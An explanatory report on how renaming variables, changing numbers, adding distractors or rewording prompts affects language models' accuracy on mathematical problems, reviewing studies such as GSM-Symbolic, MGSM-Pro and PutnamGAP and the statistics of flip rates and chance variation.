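# How notation, variable names and wording affect language models on mathematical problems, and whether that is brittleness

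## What does it mean for a model to be sensitive to how a problem is written?

A language model that solves a mathematical problem may fail the same problem after someone renames a variable, adds an irrelevant sentence or rewords the instruction. *Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, 2026) treats such failures as grounds for suspecting that the model matches surface patterns, since a solver that understood the problem would give the same answer whatever names were used. *Models Can and Should Embrace the Communicative Nature of Human-Generated Math* (Boguraev, Lipkin and colleagues, 2024) starts from the Communicative Math Hypothesis, the view that written mathematics conveys its writers' intentions as well as its symbols. On this view, sensitivity to names and phrasing may be something useful that the model has learned.

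### From text to tokens

Before a model processes a problem, software splits the text into tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words, digits and punctuation marks. Equivalent wordings therefore reach the model as different sequences of tokens. Even an accidental double space makes the sequence longer, and *perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for making small harmless edits, lists cases where a slip of that size turned a right answer into a wrong one. The model uses the sequence to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer appears. It usually picks partly at random, so the same model can answer the same text differently on two occasions.

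The probabilities come from training. Developers run the model over enormous amounts of text, much of it from the Internet, and adjust its internal numbers until it predicts the next word well. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, argued that this training affects how models perform even on tasks that seem unrelated to prediction. For example, GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but made a mistake when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. The arithmetic is about equally hard, but people write the first formula far more often. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found the same tendency, though weaker, in OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model (one that writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers).

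Mathematical writers follow conventions when they choose letters, even though a variable is logically a placeholder. *MAMUT* (2025) points out that the rules for expanding (a + b)² and (c + d)² are the same statement. *Identifier Namespaces in Mathematical Notation* (2016) matched letters to their usual meanings in different areas, and found R for a ring and k for a field in algebra, t for time in the study of differential equations, and K for the strike price of an option in mathematical economics. Boguraev and colleagues note that functions are often called f and g. A model that learns to predict such text will learn these conventions along with the algebra, because they improve its predictions.

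### One problem in five forms

The problem below is adapted from an example in *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning* (Stolfo, Jin and colleagues, 2022). The answer is 25 in every row.

| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Solve this problem. Mark has 12 trees in his yard. He plants 13 more. How many trees does he have now? |
| Renamed | Solve this problem. Aisha has 12 roses in her yard. She plants 13 more. How many roses does she have now? |
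| With a distractor | Solve this problem. Mark has 12 trees in his yard. Four of them are taller than his house. He plants 13 more. How many trees does he have now? |
| Numbers written differently | Solve this problem. Mark has twelve trees in his yard. He plants thirteen more. How many trees does he have now? |
| New instruction | Find the answer and write it on the last line. Mark has 12 trees in his yard. He plants 13 more. How many trees does he have now? |

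The second row is a surface rename, which consistently replaces people, objects or variables with others. In algebra, this could mean changing x to n or to a whole word. A distractor is a sentence that is irrelevant to the solution. The last row changes the prompt template, the fixed instruction and answer format that a tester puts around every problem.

An edit is a meaning-preserving change if it leaves the mathematics, the correct answer and the intended difficulty as they were. A rename meets that standard almost by construction. A free paraphrase has to earn it. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, had one model write paraphrases of test questions, then discarded any that failed two automatic checks of meaning, and finally gave about 1,250 of the surviving pairs to human annotators. The annotators agreed that the two questions asked exactly the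 same thing in 92 to 98% of cases, depending on the problem set. That is good, but the remaining 2 to 8% is about the size of many of the accuracy changes that researchers go on to report. (A stricter check with several judges left the conclusions of Faghih and colleagues standing.)

### Two demands on a solver

A program that prints 25 for every question is unaffected by rewording, so consistency alone does not make a good solver. A good solver has to keep the same answer when a change to the problem is irrelevant, but it also has to respond when a change affects the correct answer.

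Stolfo and colleagues turned this into a causal model. They split a word problem into its surface wording S, the arithmetic operations O that the wording calls for, and the numbers N. O and N determine the correct result G, and R is the language model's prediction. In the tree problem, O is a single addition, N is (12, 13) and G is 25. The solver they sketch first extracts the operation from the text and then applies it to the numbers, so S and N influence R only through G. Any direct influence of S or N on R is unwanted.

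Changing 13 to 20 should move the model's prediction to 32. Changing 12 and 13 to 10 and 15 should leave it at 25, and so should replacing the trees with a different story that also calls for adding the two numbers. The total causal effect of the numbers is how much the prediction changes when they vary freely, and the direct causal effect is how much it changes when they vary with G held fixed. A good solver has a large total effect and a direct effect near zero.

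The thirteen GPT models tested are now old, but their results show why both demands are necessary. Several of the smaller models changed their predictions about as often when the correct result stayed the same as when it changed, so they were responding to the edits but not to whether the edits affected the result. GPT-3 Davinci-003, the newest of the thirteen, did much better on problems with two numbers, where it changed its prediction in 17% of cases after a swap of numbers that left the correct result unchanged. On problems with three numbers, that figure rose to 87%.

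More recent work applies the same two requirements. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) made edits of graded strength to questions from general, non-mathematical reasoning tests. Nearly all the models changed their answers often under the strongest edits, as they should. But they also frequently changed more than 20% of their answers at strength zero, where changing an answer counts against the model.

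Stolfo and colleagues use "sensitivity" for responding correctly to a change and "brittleness" for responding wrongly. This report uses the terms slightly differently because much of the dispute is about outputs that change without becoming wrong. Sensitivity means any change in a model's output when the text changes, whether or not the new output is wrong. Brittleness means that a correct answer becomes wrong when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. Invariance means giving the same answer before and after such a change.

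Brittleness therefore implies sensitivity, but a model can be sensitive without being brittle. It may solve the problem about Aisha's roses differently from the one about Mark's trees and still reach 25 both times. It may assign the right answer a probability of 0.95 in one version and 0.85 in the other. Renaming may even help, if the model gets the original wrong and the renamed version right.

Sensitivity to names is sometimes desirable. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, gave five models, among them Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, a few rows from scientific data tables and asked for a missing value. They scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for doing no better than predicting the average. With five example rows, the true column names raised the median R² by 0.343 compared with nameless columns. When the experimenters attached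 the same names to the wrong columns, the gain shrank to 0.046. This suggests that names carry information and that current models use it. It is less clear whether this justifies sensitivity to names in word problems, where the text already determines the answer and a character's name adds no relevant information.

### Counting losses and gains

Suppose a tester runs a model on N problems in their original form and again in a changed form. Each problem then falls into one of four categories.

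| | Right after the change | Wrong after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | s | b |
| Wrong before | c | w |

The usual measures all come from these counts:

- accuracy drop = (b − c) / N, in percentage points
- flip rate = b / N
- capability-loss rate = b / (b + s)

The accuracy drop subtracts the right answers a model gains from those it loses. The flip rate, as Han and colleagues define it, counts only the losses. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (Hao, Zhai and Wan, 2025) introduces the capability-loss rate, which divides the losses by the number of problems the model could originally solve. Hao, Zhai and Wan use this denominator because a weak model has few right answers to lose, so its accuracy drop looks small however fragile those answers are.

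One of their smaller experiments replaced the variable names in ALG514, a set of 514 algebra word problems, with strings of unrelated everyday words. The model they tested then failed 24 problems it had solved with the original names and solved 10 it had failed. Accuracy fell from 93.6% to 90.9%, a drop of 14/514 or 2.7 points. The flip rate was 24/514, or 4.7%, and the capability-loss rate was 24/481, or 5.0%. If the new names made no difference, a changed result would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 24 to 10 would occur only about 2.4% of the time. The effect is probably real, but it is considerably smaller than the 24 new failures alone would suggest.

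A change in wording can alter many answers yet leave accuracy almost unchanged, because the gains and losses cancel. One of the edits in *perturber* swaps a word for another that people often confuse with it. Its net effect on accuracy was close to zero in every model, though around fifty answers changed in each. Faghih and colleagues found the same cancellation in mathematics. GPT-4o scored 79.2% on their sample of competition problems, both in the original wording and when they took its most common verdict across the paraphrases, but the two verdicts disagreed on 9.7% of the problems.

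Papers also differ in what they call a flip. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, count any change of answer, including changes from wrong to right and from one wrong answer to another. Faghih and colleagues count only changes from right to wrong, as a share of the problems the model first answered correctly. These definitions will give quite different flip rates for the same model on the same problems.

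### What chance alone produces

Now suppose a model solves each problem in a set with probability 0.8, and a tester runs it twice on identical text. The chance that it gets a given problem right the first time and wrong the second is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the tester would record a flip rate of about 16%. On average, another 16% of problems would go from wrong to right, so the expected accuracy drop is zero. The capability-loss rate would be about 0.16/0.80, or 20%. This rate is higher for weaker models, and at a success probability of 0.3, chance alone produces a capability-loss rate of about 70%.

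So a flip rate means little without the chance flip rate, which is how often the model flips on unchanged text and cannot be calculated from accuracy alone. A model that always solves 80 problems out of 100 and never solves the other 20 also has 80% accuracy, but its chance flip rate is zero. In general, the chance flip rate is the average of p(1 − p) over the problems, where p is the probability that the model solves a given problem. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this the prediction variance. For a model with 80% accuracy it can be anywhere from 0 to 0.16, so measuring it requires running the unchanged problems more than once.

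On MATH500, a set of competition problems, Wang found that variation in a model's answers to the same question typically adds more than twice as much noise to comparisons between models as the choice of questions does. Hao and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash three times on the same 87 unaltered problems and got accuracies of 43.7%, 43.7% and 40.2%. Their main evaluation queried each model only once per problem, so its capability-loss rates include an unknown amount of chance variation.

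Many testers, including Han and colleagues and Faghih and colleagues, try to avoid the difficulty by switching off the randomness, so that the model always picks the most probable token. Identical text should then give identical answers, and any changed answer must come from the edit. But the feature of the edit being tested may not be the cause. If the right answer is only slightly more probable than a wrong one, almost any edit may change the answer.

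Repeated runs on unchanged text can show whether an edit has any effect at all, but to show that a model has trouble with renamed variables in particular, a tester also needs to compare renaming with another harmless edit of about the same size. Yang and colleagues showed how much this comparison can matter, in medicine rather than mathematics. When they changed the patient's gender in 919 exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers, which looks like evidence of bias. When they only paraphrased one sentence, it changed 14.1%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

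### The problem sets

Most of the evidence comes from four sources of problems, in rising order of difficulty.

- **GSM8K** consists of grade-school word problems, each with, as *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) puts it, a "single, unambiguous numerical answer"; GSM-Symbolic reissues 100 of them with new names and numbers.
- **MATH** collects problems from American secondary-school competitions, and MATH-500 (or MATH500) is a selection of 500 of them.
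- **AIME**, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a harder secondary-school contest in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.
- **Putnam** problems come from the William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition for university students in the United States and Canada, and most of them ask for a proof.

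## Do new names and numbers in school word problems lower accuracy?

The best-known experiment on this question, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), changed names and numbers together. It turned 100 questions from GSM8K into templates. A template for the problem about Mark's trees would replace "Mark" with a slot for any name, replace 12 and 13 with x and y, and compute the answer as x + y. Templates also carried conditions, for example that a division must come out even so that the answer stays a whole number. Filling each template 50 times produced 50 versions of the 100-question test, or 5,000 new questions.

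The 25 models tested ranged from open-weight models with 2 billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. Most did worse on the rewrites than on the originals. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, fell from 53.0% to an average of 41.4%, and Google's Gemma 2 9B fell from 87.0% to 79.1%. GPT-4o's score barely changed (95.0% to 94.9%), and o1-mini's rose by 1.5 points. Scores also varied between sets of rewrites, with a gap of more than 12 points between Gemma 2 9B's best and worst sets.

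Mirzadeh and colleagues then changed only the names (of people, places, foods and currencies), only the numbers, or both. With new names only, a model's original score usually lay near the middle of its 50 new scores, so the average drop was small. New numbers lowered the average score and made the scores vary more, and changing both names and numbers increased both effects.

The paper's conclusion was about reasoning in general. Its hypothesis was that models do not reason logically and instead "attempt to replicate the reasoning steps observed in their training data". The researchers suspected that some GSM8K questions had leaked into that data, which would make the original wording unusually easy. They were also troubled by the spread under new names, because they would not expect a schoolchild who understood the mathematics to vary so much. (Part of their case rested on a separate test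 with irrelevant clauses, where the drops were much larger.)

The names-only result fits poorly with this conclusion, because changing only the names preserves a problem's meaning and had little effect on average accuracy. Most of the drop came with the new numbers, which change the arithmetic and the correct answer. A model may fail the new version because it had memorised the old one, or because the new arithmetic is harder.

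### How much of the drop could be noise?

To check whether the drop was real, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether the average of the 50 new scores differed from the original score. Their test treated the original score as exact, but it came from 100 questions with one answer each, so a single lucky or unlucky answer moves it by a percentage point. Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov objected that the test should treat both the original and new scores as coming from samples. In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that their results are not statistically significant under those assumptions, but rejected the assumptions.

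Their reply concerns names alone. They argue that a true reasoner's answers should not behave like coin tosses. It should solve either every renamed version of a question or none of them. They showed that, for some questions, Gemma 2 9B solves some renamed versions and fails others.

These flips are good evidence that the models' answers are not invariant to renaming. They are weaker evidence of a general tendency to brittleness, since some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, leaving average accuracy about the same. They also do not show that names have a special role, because Mirzadeh and colleagues did not compare renaming with another edit of similar size.

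### The re-evaluation

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the main experiment, with names and numbers both changed, on 20 of the open-weight models. For each one they fitted a statistical model that they write as

Correct ~ Variant + (1|Id)

Written out, this is log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ · Variant + u, where p is the probability of a correct answer and Variant is 0 for an original question and 1 for a rewrite. The term u takes one value per template (Id is the template's number) and represents how easy or hard that template is for the model. The coefficient of interest, β₁, is usually reported as the odds ratio exp(β₁). An odds ratio of 0.5 means that rewriting a question halves the odds of a correct answer. If the model would solve the original 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1), it would solve the rewrite 67% of the time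 (2 to 1).

The term u is there because the 50 variants of a template are not independent observations. They have nearly the same story and need the same steps, so a model that fails one tends to fail the others. The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 27B answered the original and its variants either all correctly or all incorrectly for 56 of the 100 templates. If answers within a template had a correlation of 0.5, 50 of them would provide about as much information about a model's general accuracy as answers to two unrelated questions. Treating all 5,000 answers as independent would greatly understate the uncertainty.

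To measure the uncertainty, Długosz and colleagues used a bootstrap over templates. They drew 100 templates at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and included each drawn template's original question and all 50 variants. They then refitted the statistical model to this sample, and repeated the process 2,000 times. The spread of the resulting estimates of β₁ shows how much the answer depends on which questions were in the test.

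Nineteen of the 20 models did worse on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. The drop was statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold for eight models. But 20 tests at that threshold would produce one false positive on average even if the variants had no effect, so the researchers also applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 20, the next smallest by 19 and so on. After the correction, only Phi-2's drop of 20.3 points remained significant. The next smallest p-value, for Phi-3.5-mini, rose from 0.013 to 0.25.

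The experiment can miss quite large effects because each original question contributes only one answer. These results therefore don't show that 19 models, or even 12, are unaffected. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B lost 7.1 points, and even that drop was not statistically significant. Nearly all the results went in the same direction, which also suggests a real effect. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because all the models took the same questions and a few unusually easy originals would have raised all their scores on the original set. A loss of around five points is probably typical for small models of that generation, but there is too little data to establish it for most of them individually, and far too little to judge whether they reason.

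The two sets of results also disagree in places. Mirzadeh and colleagues reported a drop of 24.4 points for Gemma 7B, the largest in their table, while Długosz and colleagues found a drop of 0.3. The re-evaluation attributes such gaps mainly to changes in the downloadable model files, but a simpler explanation in this case may be that the original table contains copied entries. It lists the same variant score, 25.6%, for the basic and the instruction-tuned Gemma 7B, although their scores on the original questions are 17 points apart. Four other pairs of basic and instruction-tuned models also have identical variant scores.

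### Larger numbers in the rewritten questions

Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to keep the new numbers close to the old ones, but they had to widen some ranges to find 50 valid fillings for every template. They judged the effect to be minor. Długosz and colleagues compared the integers in the question texts and found a clear shift towards larger values in the variants. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic was 0.12, which means that at the cut-off where the two distributions differ most, the share of integers below it is 12 percentage points higher in the originals than in the variants.

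Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the individual calculations in the answers of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B and found 98.9% of them correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. They took this as reassurance, but errors accumulate over a solution. If a solution needs four calculations and any error makes the answer wrong, those rates give 95.7% and 93.4% correct solutions, a loss of 2.3 points from arithmetic alone. The model's total drop in accuracy was 7.9 points in the original study and 3.4 in the re-evaluation.

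Długosz and colleagues controlled for the size of numbers by giving each question a score γ, the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the integers written in it as digits. Mark's 12 and 13 trees give a γ of about 2.2, and 120 and 130 trees would give 4.2, so each extra digit adds about one. They then added γ to the formula:

Correct ~ Variant + γ + (1|Id)

This analysis covered the eight models with a significant drop. Larger numbers were associated with lower accuracy in four of them, and in Phi-2 each extra digit multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 0.76. With γ in the formula, the difference between originals and variants remained significant in four models (Phi-2, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and, barely, Mathstral 7B) but not in the other four. After correction for multiple tests, it again remained significant only in Phi-2.

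γ is a crude measure. It leaves out fractions and numbers written as words, and it takes no account of whether a sum involves carrying, so some of the remaining drop may still be arithmetic. A cleaner approach is to fix the range of the numbers when writing the questions. Yang, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Numerical Variations in Mathematical Reasoning*, did this with GSM8K templates, using ranges such as 1–99 and 1–9,999, and sorted calculation errors from reasoning errors.

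### Five prompt formats

The original prompt template contains eight solved examples, each beginning "Let's think step by step". Długosz and colleagues tried four alternatives on the same eight models. The first reworded the solved examples. The second divided each solution into sections headed "Given", "To find" and "Solution". The other two, one plain and one structured, had the model write a short Python function so that the computer did the arithmetic.

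The table shows the accuracy drop in percentage points under each format. A negative number means the model did better on the variants. The second column gives the p-value under the original format, and the third gives the p-value for the same format after controlling for γ.

| Model | p | p with γ | Original format | Reworded | Sections | Code | Structured code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
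| Phi-2 | <0.001 | <0.001 | 20.3 | 8.0 | 17.0 | −3.6 | 2.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.013 | 0.239 | 7.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.024 | 0.013 | 7.9 | 5.5 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 0.025 | 0.207 | 8.5 | 0.3 | 5.8 | −2.4 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.026 | 0.013 | 7.6 | 4.4 | 2.8 | −7.1 | −0.9 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.030 | 0.081 | 7.0 | 10.1 | −2.5 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Mathstral 7B | 0.042 | 0.046 | 6.9 | 4.3 | 0.3 | −3.9 | −1.6 |
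| Gemma 7B Instruct | 0.043 | 0.133 | 8.2 | −0.6 | 0.7 | 6.4 | 2.4 |

In five of the eight models, the drop was no longer significant under any alternative format. It remained significant for Phi-2 with both worded formats, for Gemma 2B with the reworded examples and, barely, for Phi-3.5-mini with plain code (p = 0.0495).

From these patterns, Długosz and colleagues proposed different explanations for different models. The evidence is most convincing for Phi-2. Its accuracy dropped sharply whenever it had to calculate in words, but the drop disappeared when Python did the calculations, as did its trouble with large numbers. This suggests the model could set up the problems but was weak at arithmetic. For Gemma 2B, they suggested fragile variable binding, meaning difficulty keeping track of which value belongs to which object, because the format with sections removed its drop. But the drop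 disappeared mostly because Gemma 2B got worse at the original problems. Its accuracy on them fell from 21% in the reworded format to 12% in the one with sections, while its accuracy on the variants rose from 10.9% to 14.5%.

Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral showed a significant drop only in the original format, and large numbers had little effect on them there. The researchers found no better explanation for this drop than reliance on patterns learned in training. Llama 3 8B's score on the original questions fell from 55% to 21% with the reworded examples and to 16% with the sections, and many of its answers were empty. These layout changes lowered its accuracy several times more than new names and numbers did. Długosz and colleagues compare this to dual-task interference in people, where doing two tasks at once worsens performance on both. Here the tasks would be solving the problem and following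 an unfamiliar layout.

I would not lean hard on these profiles, a reader might fairly say, and the design gives some reason for that caution.

The researchers retested only the eight models that had shown large drops the first time, and a group chosen for extreme results will usually look less extreme on a second test, even if the format makes no difference. A drop can also lose significance after changing only slightly. Gemma 2 9B's drop was no longer significant with the reworded examples, but it had only shrunk from 7.9 points to 5.5. Długosz and colleagues call the profiles hypotheses, to be checked by looking inside the models.

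The re-evaluation is narrower than its title suggests. It covers 20 non-proprietary models, all with under 30 billion parameters and from the same generation as the original study. The researchers left out the questions with distractors. They also did not repeat the condition in which only the names change, so their results concern names and numbers changed together.

### Names separated from numbers

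The best evidence on names alone comes from *MGSM-Pro* (Xu, Uemura and colleagues, 2026). They made templates from 248 questions in MGSM, a translated selection of GSM8K, and filled each one five times in nine languages: English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Swahili, Amharic, Igbo, Yoruba and Twi. Native speakers supplied local names, so a Swahili question might feature Zainabu instead of Carla. The table gives average percentage accuracy across the nine languages for some of the 18 models.

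| Model | Original | New names | New numbers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 90.2 | 89.1 | 86.2 | 85.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83.9 | 83.6 | 76.5 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 80.6 | 79.5 | 74.2 | 74.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.5 | 79.1 | 65.9 | 65.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 62.0 | 59.7 | 39.1 | 39.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.9 | 54.5 | 32.3 | 32.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 51.8 | 52.3 | 34.8 | 34.7 |

Changing only the names barely affected accuracy in strong or weak models. Across the 17 models with names-only results, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 2.3 points to a gain of 1.6, with an average loss of 0.3. Changing the numbers lowered every model's accuracy by at least 3.3 points, and Gemma 2 27B's by 22.9. Changing the names as well as the numbers made almost no further difference.

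The averages hide a small effect in English, where 14 of the 17 models did worse with new names. The median loss was 1.6 points, or about four questions out of 248, and even strong models lost accuracy (Gemini 3.0 Pro went from 98.0% to 96.3%). This could be because the original English questions leaked into training data, or because a few templates read oddly once filled in. Gemma 2 27B is an outlier, with losses of 9.8 points in English and 16.6 in French. But it gained 5.8 points in Chinese, so a general weakness with unfamiliar names is unlikely to explain its losses.

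Much of the accuracy lost to new numbers seems to come from arithmetic errors, at least in some models. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify the errors of two models on the renumbered questions, allowing more than one label per answer. In English, Gemini 2.5 Flash made arithmetic errors on 14.8% of questions, logical errors on 4.8% and linguistic errors on 0.8%, while DeepSeek V3 made arithmetic errors on 4.0% and logical errors on 5.2%. In Twi, DeepSeek V3 often misunderstood the question, making linguistic errors on 62.0% of questions and arithmetic errors on 3.2%. Human checkers reviewed Gemini 2.5 Flash's errors in Chinese and Yoruba and agreed with at least 98% of the arithmetic labels.

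Xu and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning where they could and set it to the minimum elsewhere. Longer reasoning should catch arithmetic slips, so these figures probably overstate how much accuracy the same models would lose from new numbers in ordinary use.

### Rewriting the number or the whole story

In *GSM-Identity*, Negi, Puccetti and Esuli (2026) replaced numbers in GSM8K with less obvious expressions of equal value, much as one might write 12 as 3 × 4. Among models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, those trained for mathematics kept most of their accuracy, while general-purpose models lost a good deal. Models of around 7 billion parameters did about as well on the altered questions as the people tested, and models above 70 billion were more accurate and less affected. The edit preserves the answer but adds a step to the work, so a loss of accuracy here is not brittleness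 in the strict sense. These results do not show whether new names lower accuracy.

*GSM-SEM* (2026) describes a method that goes beyond renaming. It changes the entities in a problem, their attributes and the relationships between them, while keeping the original calculation and answer and aiming for similar difficulty. Humans validated all three resulting problem sets. Accuracy fell consistently across 14 models, and it fell further when the new stories were combined with the changes from GSM-Symbolic. Larger numbers cannot explain a drop when the calculation is the same. The likelier cause is that the model has to work out a new situation from the text, which is harder than reading "Aisha" in place of "Mark".

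## Does renaming the variables matter in harder mathematics?

Letters in university mathematics carry more information than the names in school word problems, and a long proof may use a dozen of them at once. Renaming them could therefore hurt a model's performance more than renaming does in word problems.

Early evidence came from programming problems, whose descriptions also define variables. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports that AlphaCode, a model that wrote programs for coding contests, did use the problem descriptions, which its developers tested by altering them in various ways. Shirafuji, Watanobe and colleagues tested variable names in *Exploring the Robustness of Large Language Models for Solving Programming Problems* (2023). They had Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, write 20 programs for each of about ten beginners' problems. Replacing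 names such as H and W with long random identifiers cut the share of correct programs from 54.9% to 34.0%. Shuffling the names, so that H meant the width and W the height, lowered the share about as much (52.0% to 32.8%), and using plain a, b and c lowered it less (54.6% to 42.0%). ChatGPT was far less sensitive than Codex to the layout of a problem, but the researchers did not test it with new names.

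### Four renames and a rewrite

The largest test in mathematics is PutnamGAP, a dataset that Hao and colleagues built from 1,051 Putnam problems set between 1938 and 2024. About three quarters of them ask for a proof. Each problem comes in four renamed versions, with descriptive, unrelated, misleading or garbled names for its variables. A fifth version, the kernel rewrite, changes the setting and usually the answer, but is meant to keep the plan of the proof.

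Hao and colleagues illustrate the versions with a problem from 1938. A buoy consists of a cylinder and two equal cones, each as tall as the cylinder. For a given surface area, what shape has the greatest volume? The standard solution calls the radius r, the height h and the volume V, and finds that the best ratio h/r is 2√5/5, or about 0.89. This is how the formula for the volume looks under each rename:

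| Version | Formula |
|---|---|
| Original | V = (5/3)π · r² · h |
| Descriptive | volume = (5/3)π · radius² · altitude |
| Unrelated | calendar = (5/3)π · monument² · daybreak |
| Misleading | surfacearea = (5/3)π · perimeterlength² · depthvalue |
| Garbled | mnbvcxza = (5/3)π · qzxwvtnp² · yrklsfhd |

In the kernel rewrite, the buoy has only one cone, half as tall as the cylinder, and the flat bottom of the cylinder counts towards the surface area. The solver still has to write area and volume in terms of r and h, eliminate one of these variables, differentiate, check the endpoints and find the ratio. But the ratio k = h/r is now the solution of 15k³ − 32k² + 96k − 128 = 0, which is about 1.55.

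The question about the buoy contains no variables, so all four "renamed" questions in the dataset are identical to the original, and only the reference solution changes. A model that solves the original and then fails the garbled version has failed the same text on a second attempt. Any other Putnam problem stated entirely in words would also add chance failures to the results without testing the effect of names. A problem about the curve y = c cosh(x/c), by contrast, has variables to rename.

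### Accuracy under each version

Hao and colleagues tested 18 models once on each version and had another language model grade the solutions. The table shows percentage accuracy for seven of the 18.

| Model | Original | Descriptive | Unrelated | Misleading | Garbled | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4 | 75.2 | 74.3 | 72.8 | 72.9 | 63.5 |
| Grok 4 | 60.1 | 59.0 | 56.6 | 55.9 | 55.2 | 45.5 |
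| o3 | 51.5 | 52.8 | 47.6 | 49.5 | 46.8 | 38.6 |
| o4-mini | 41.5 | 43.0 | 38.3 | 38.5 | 40.4 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3 | 28.2 | 29.3 | 27.3 | 26.9 | 26.5 | 14.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.5 | 23.0 | 22.2 | 21.7 | 21.4 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 6.5 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 3.0 |

Across all 18 models, the average drop was 0.8 points with descriptive names, 2.7 with unrelated names, 2.9 with misleading names and 3.2 with garbled names. The drop with the rewrites was 10.0 points.

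The descriptive names are a useful comparison for the other three kinds because they change the text by a similar amount. They also replace a familiar letter with a long string, but they keep the clue to what the variable stands for. All 18 models did worse with garbled names than with descriptive ones, by 2.4 points on average. This is good evidence that a name's meaning has its own effect, and that the effect is small. Misleading names lowered scores no more than meaningless ones did. Ma and colleagues found something similar in their data tables, where predictions were about as good with names borrowed from another field as with no names.

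Hao and colleagues later tested a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on a sample of 100 problems. Its accuracy fell by 3.5 points with descriptive names, 4.7 with unrelated names, 8.1 with misleading names, 11.8 with garbled names and 23.7 on the rewrites. Some calls returned no usable answer, so each figure is based on fewer than 90 problems. Among the renames, only the garbled names had a statistically significant effect (p = 0.021), and it would not remain significant after correcting for the four renames tested. These results give no sign that newer models have stopped reacting to names, but the sample is too small to show that they react more strongly. The researchers also tested Intel's DeepMath, an agent that can run Python code, on 40 problems. It solved 27.5% of the originals and between 15.0% and 22.5% of the renamed versions, but none of the differences was significant.

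The effect also appears outside Putnam problems. On 159 of the harder problems in MATH, all six models tested did worse under both of the renames that Hao and colleagues tried, and GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, dropped 21.4 points with garbled names. On ALG514, a set of algebra word problems, garbled names made one model miss 35 problems it had previously solved and solve 13 it had previously missed, so its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 89.3%.

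### Why is the capability-loss rate so high?

Hao and colleagues report that after variables were renamed, models failed a median of 40% of the problems they had originally solved (the capability-loss rate). Accuracy fell by only one to three points because newly solved problems offset most of these losses.

The approximate numbers of losses and gains follow from the capability-loss rates and accuracies of all 18 models combined. On average, a model solved 283 of every 1,000 original problems. The changes after that were:

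| Version | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 85 | 77 | 8 |
| Unrelated | 95 | 68 | 27 |
| Misleading | 101 | 72 | 29 |
| Garbled | 101 | 69 | 32 |
| Rewrite | 162 | 62 | 100 |

With descriptive names, the models failed 30% of the problems they had previously solved, and solved almost as many that they had previously failed. We would expect this if the names made little difference and the models were inconsistent on hard problems.

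Hao and colleagues have no repeat-run control for the renames, because their three runs of DeepSeek-V4-Flash cover only the originals and the rewrites. They also do not report how often individual problems changed from right to wrong. The drop on the rewrites was between 19.5 and 26.4 points in each run, so chance variation between runs does not explain it.

The gains allow a rough estimate of how many losses would occur by chance if the text were unchanged. Suppose that renaming can make a problem harder for a model but never easier. If the model solves the original with probability p and the renamed version with probability q, then q is at most p. The chance of going from wrong to right is (1 − p)q. The chance of going from right to wrong on unchanged text is p(1 − p), which is at least as large. So chance alone must account for at least as many losses as there are gains. With garbled names,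 that is at least 69 of the 101 losses. That leaves at most 32, or about 11% of the problems the models had solved, compared with an overall loss rate of 36%.

The assumption may be too strong, because rewording sometimes helps. *Same Task, Different Statement* (2026) restated mathematics, logic and coding problems, and used the results to choose which of 1,064 new problems to restate. Accuracy on the chosen problems rose by 11%. If some renames also help, some of the gains in PutnamGAP are real effects, and chance explains fewer of the losses. Even so, a median loss rate of 40% is not evidence that renaming stops a model from solving 40% of the problems it otherwise can.

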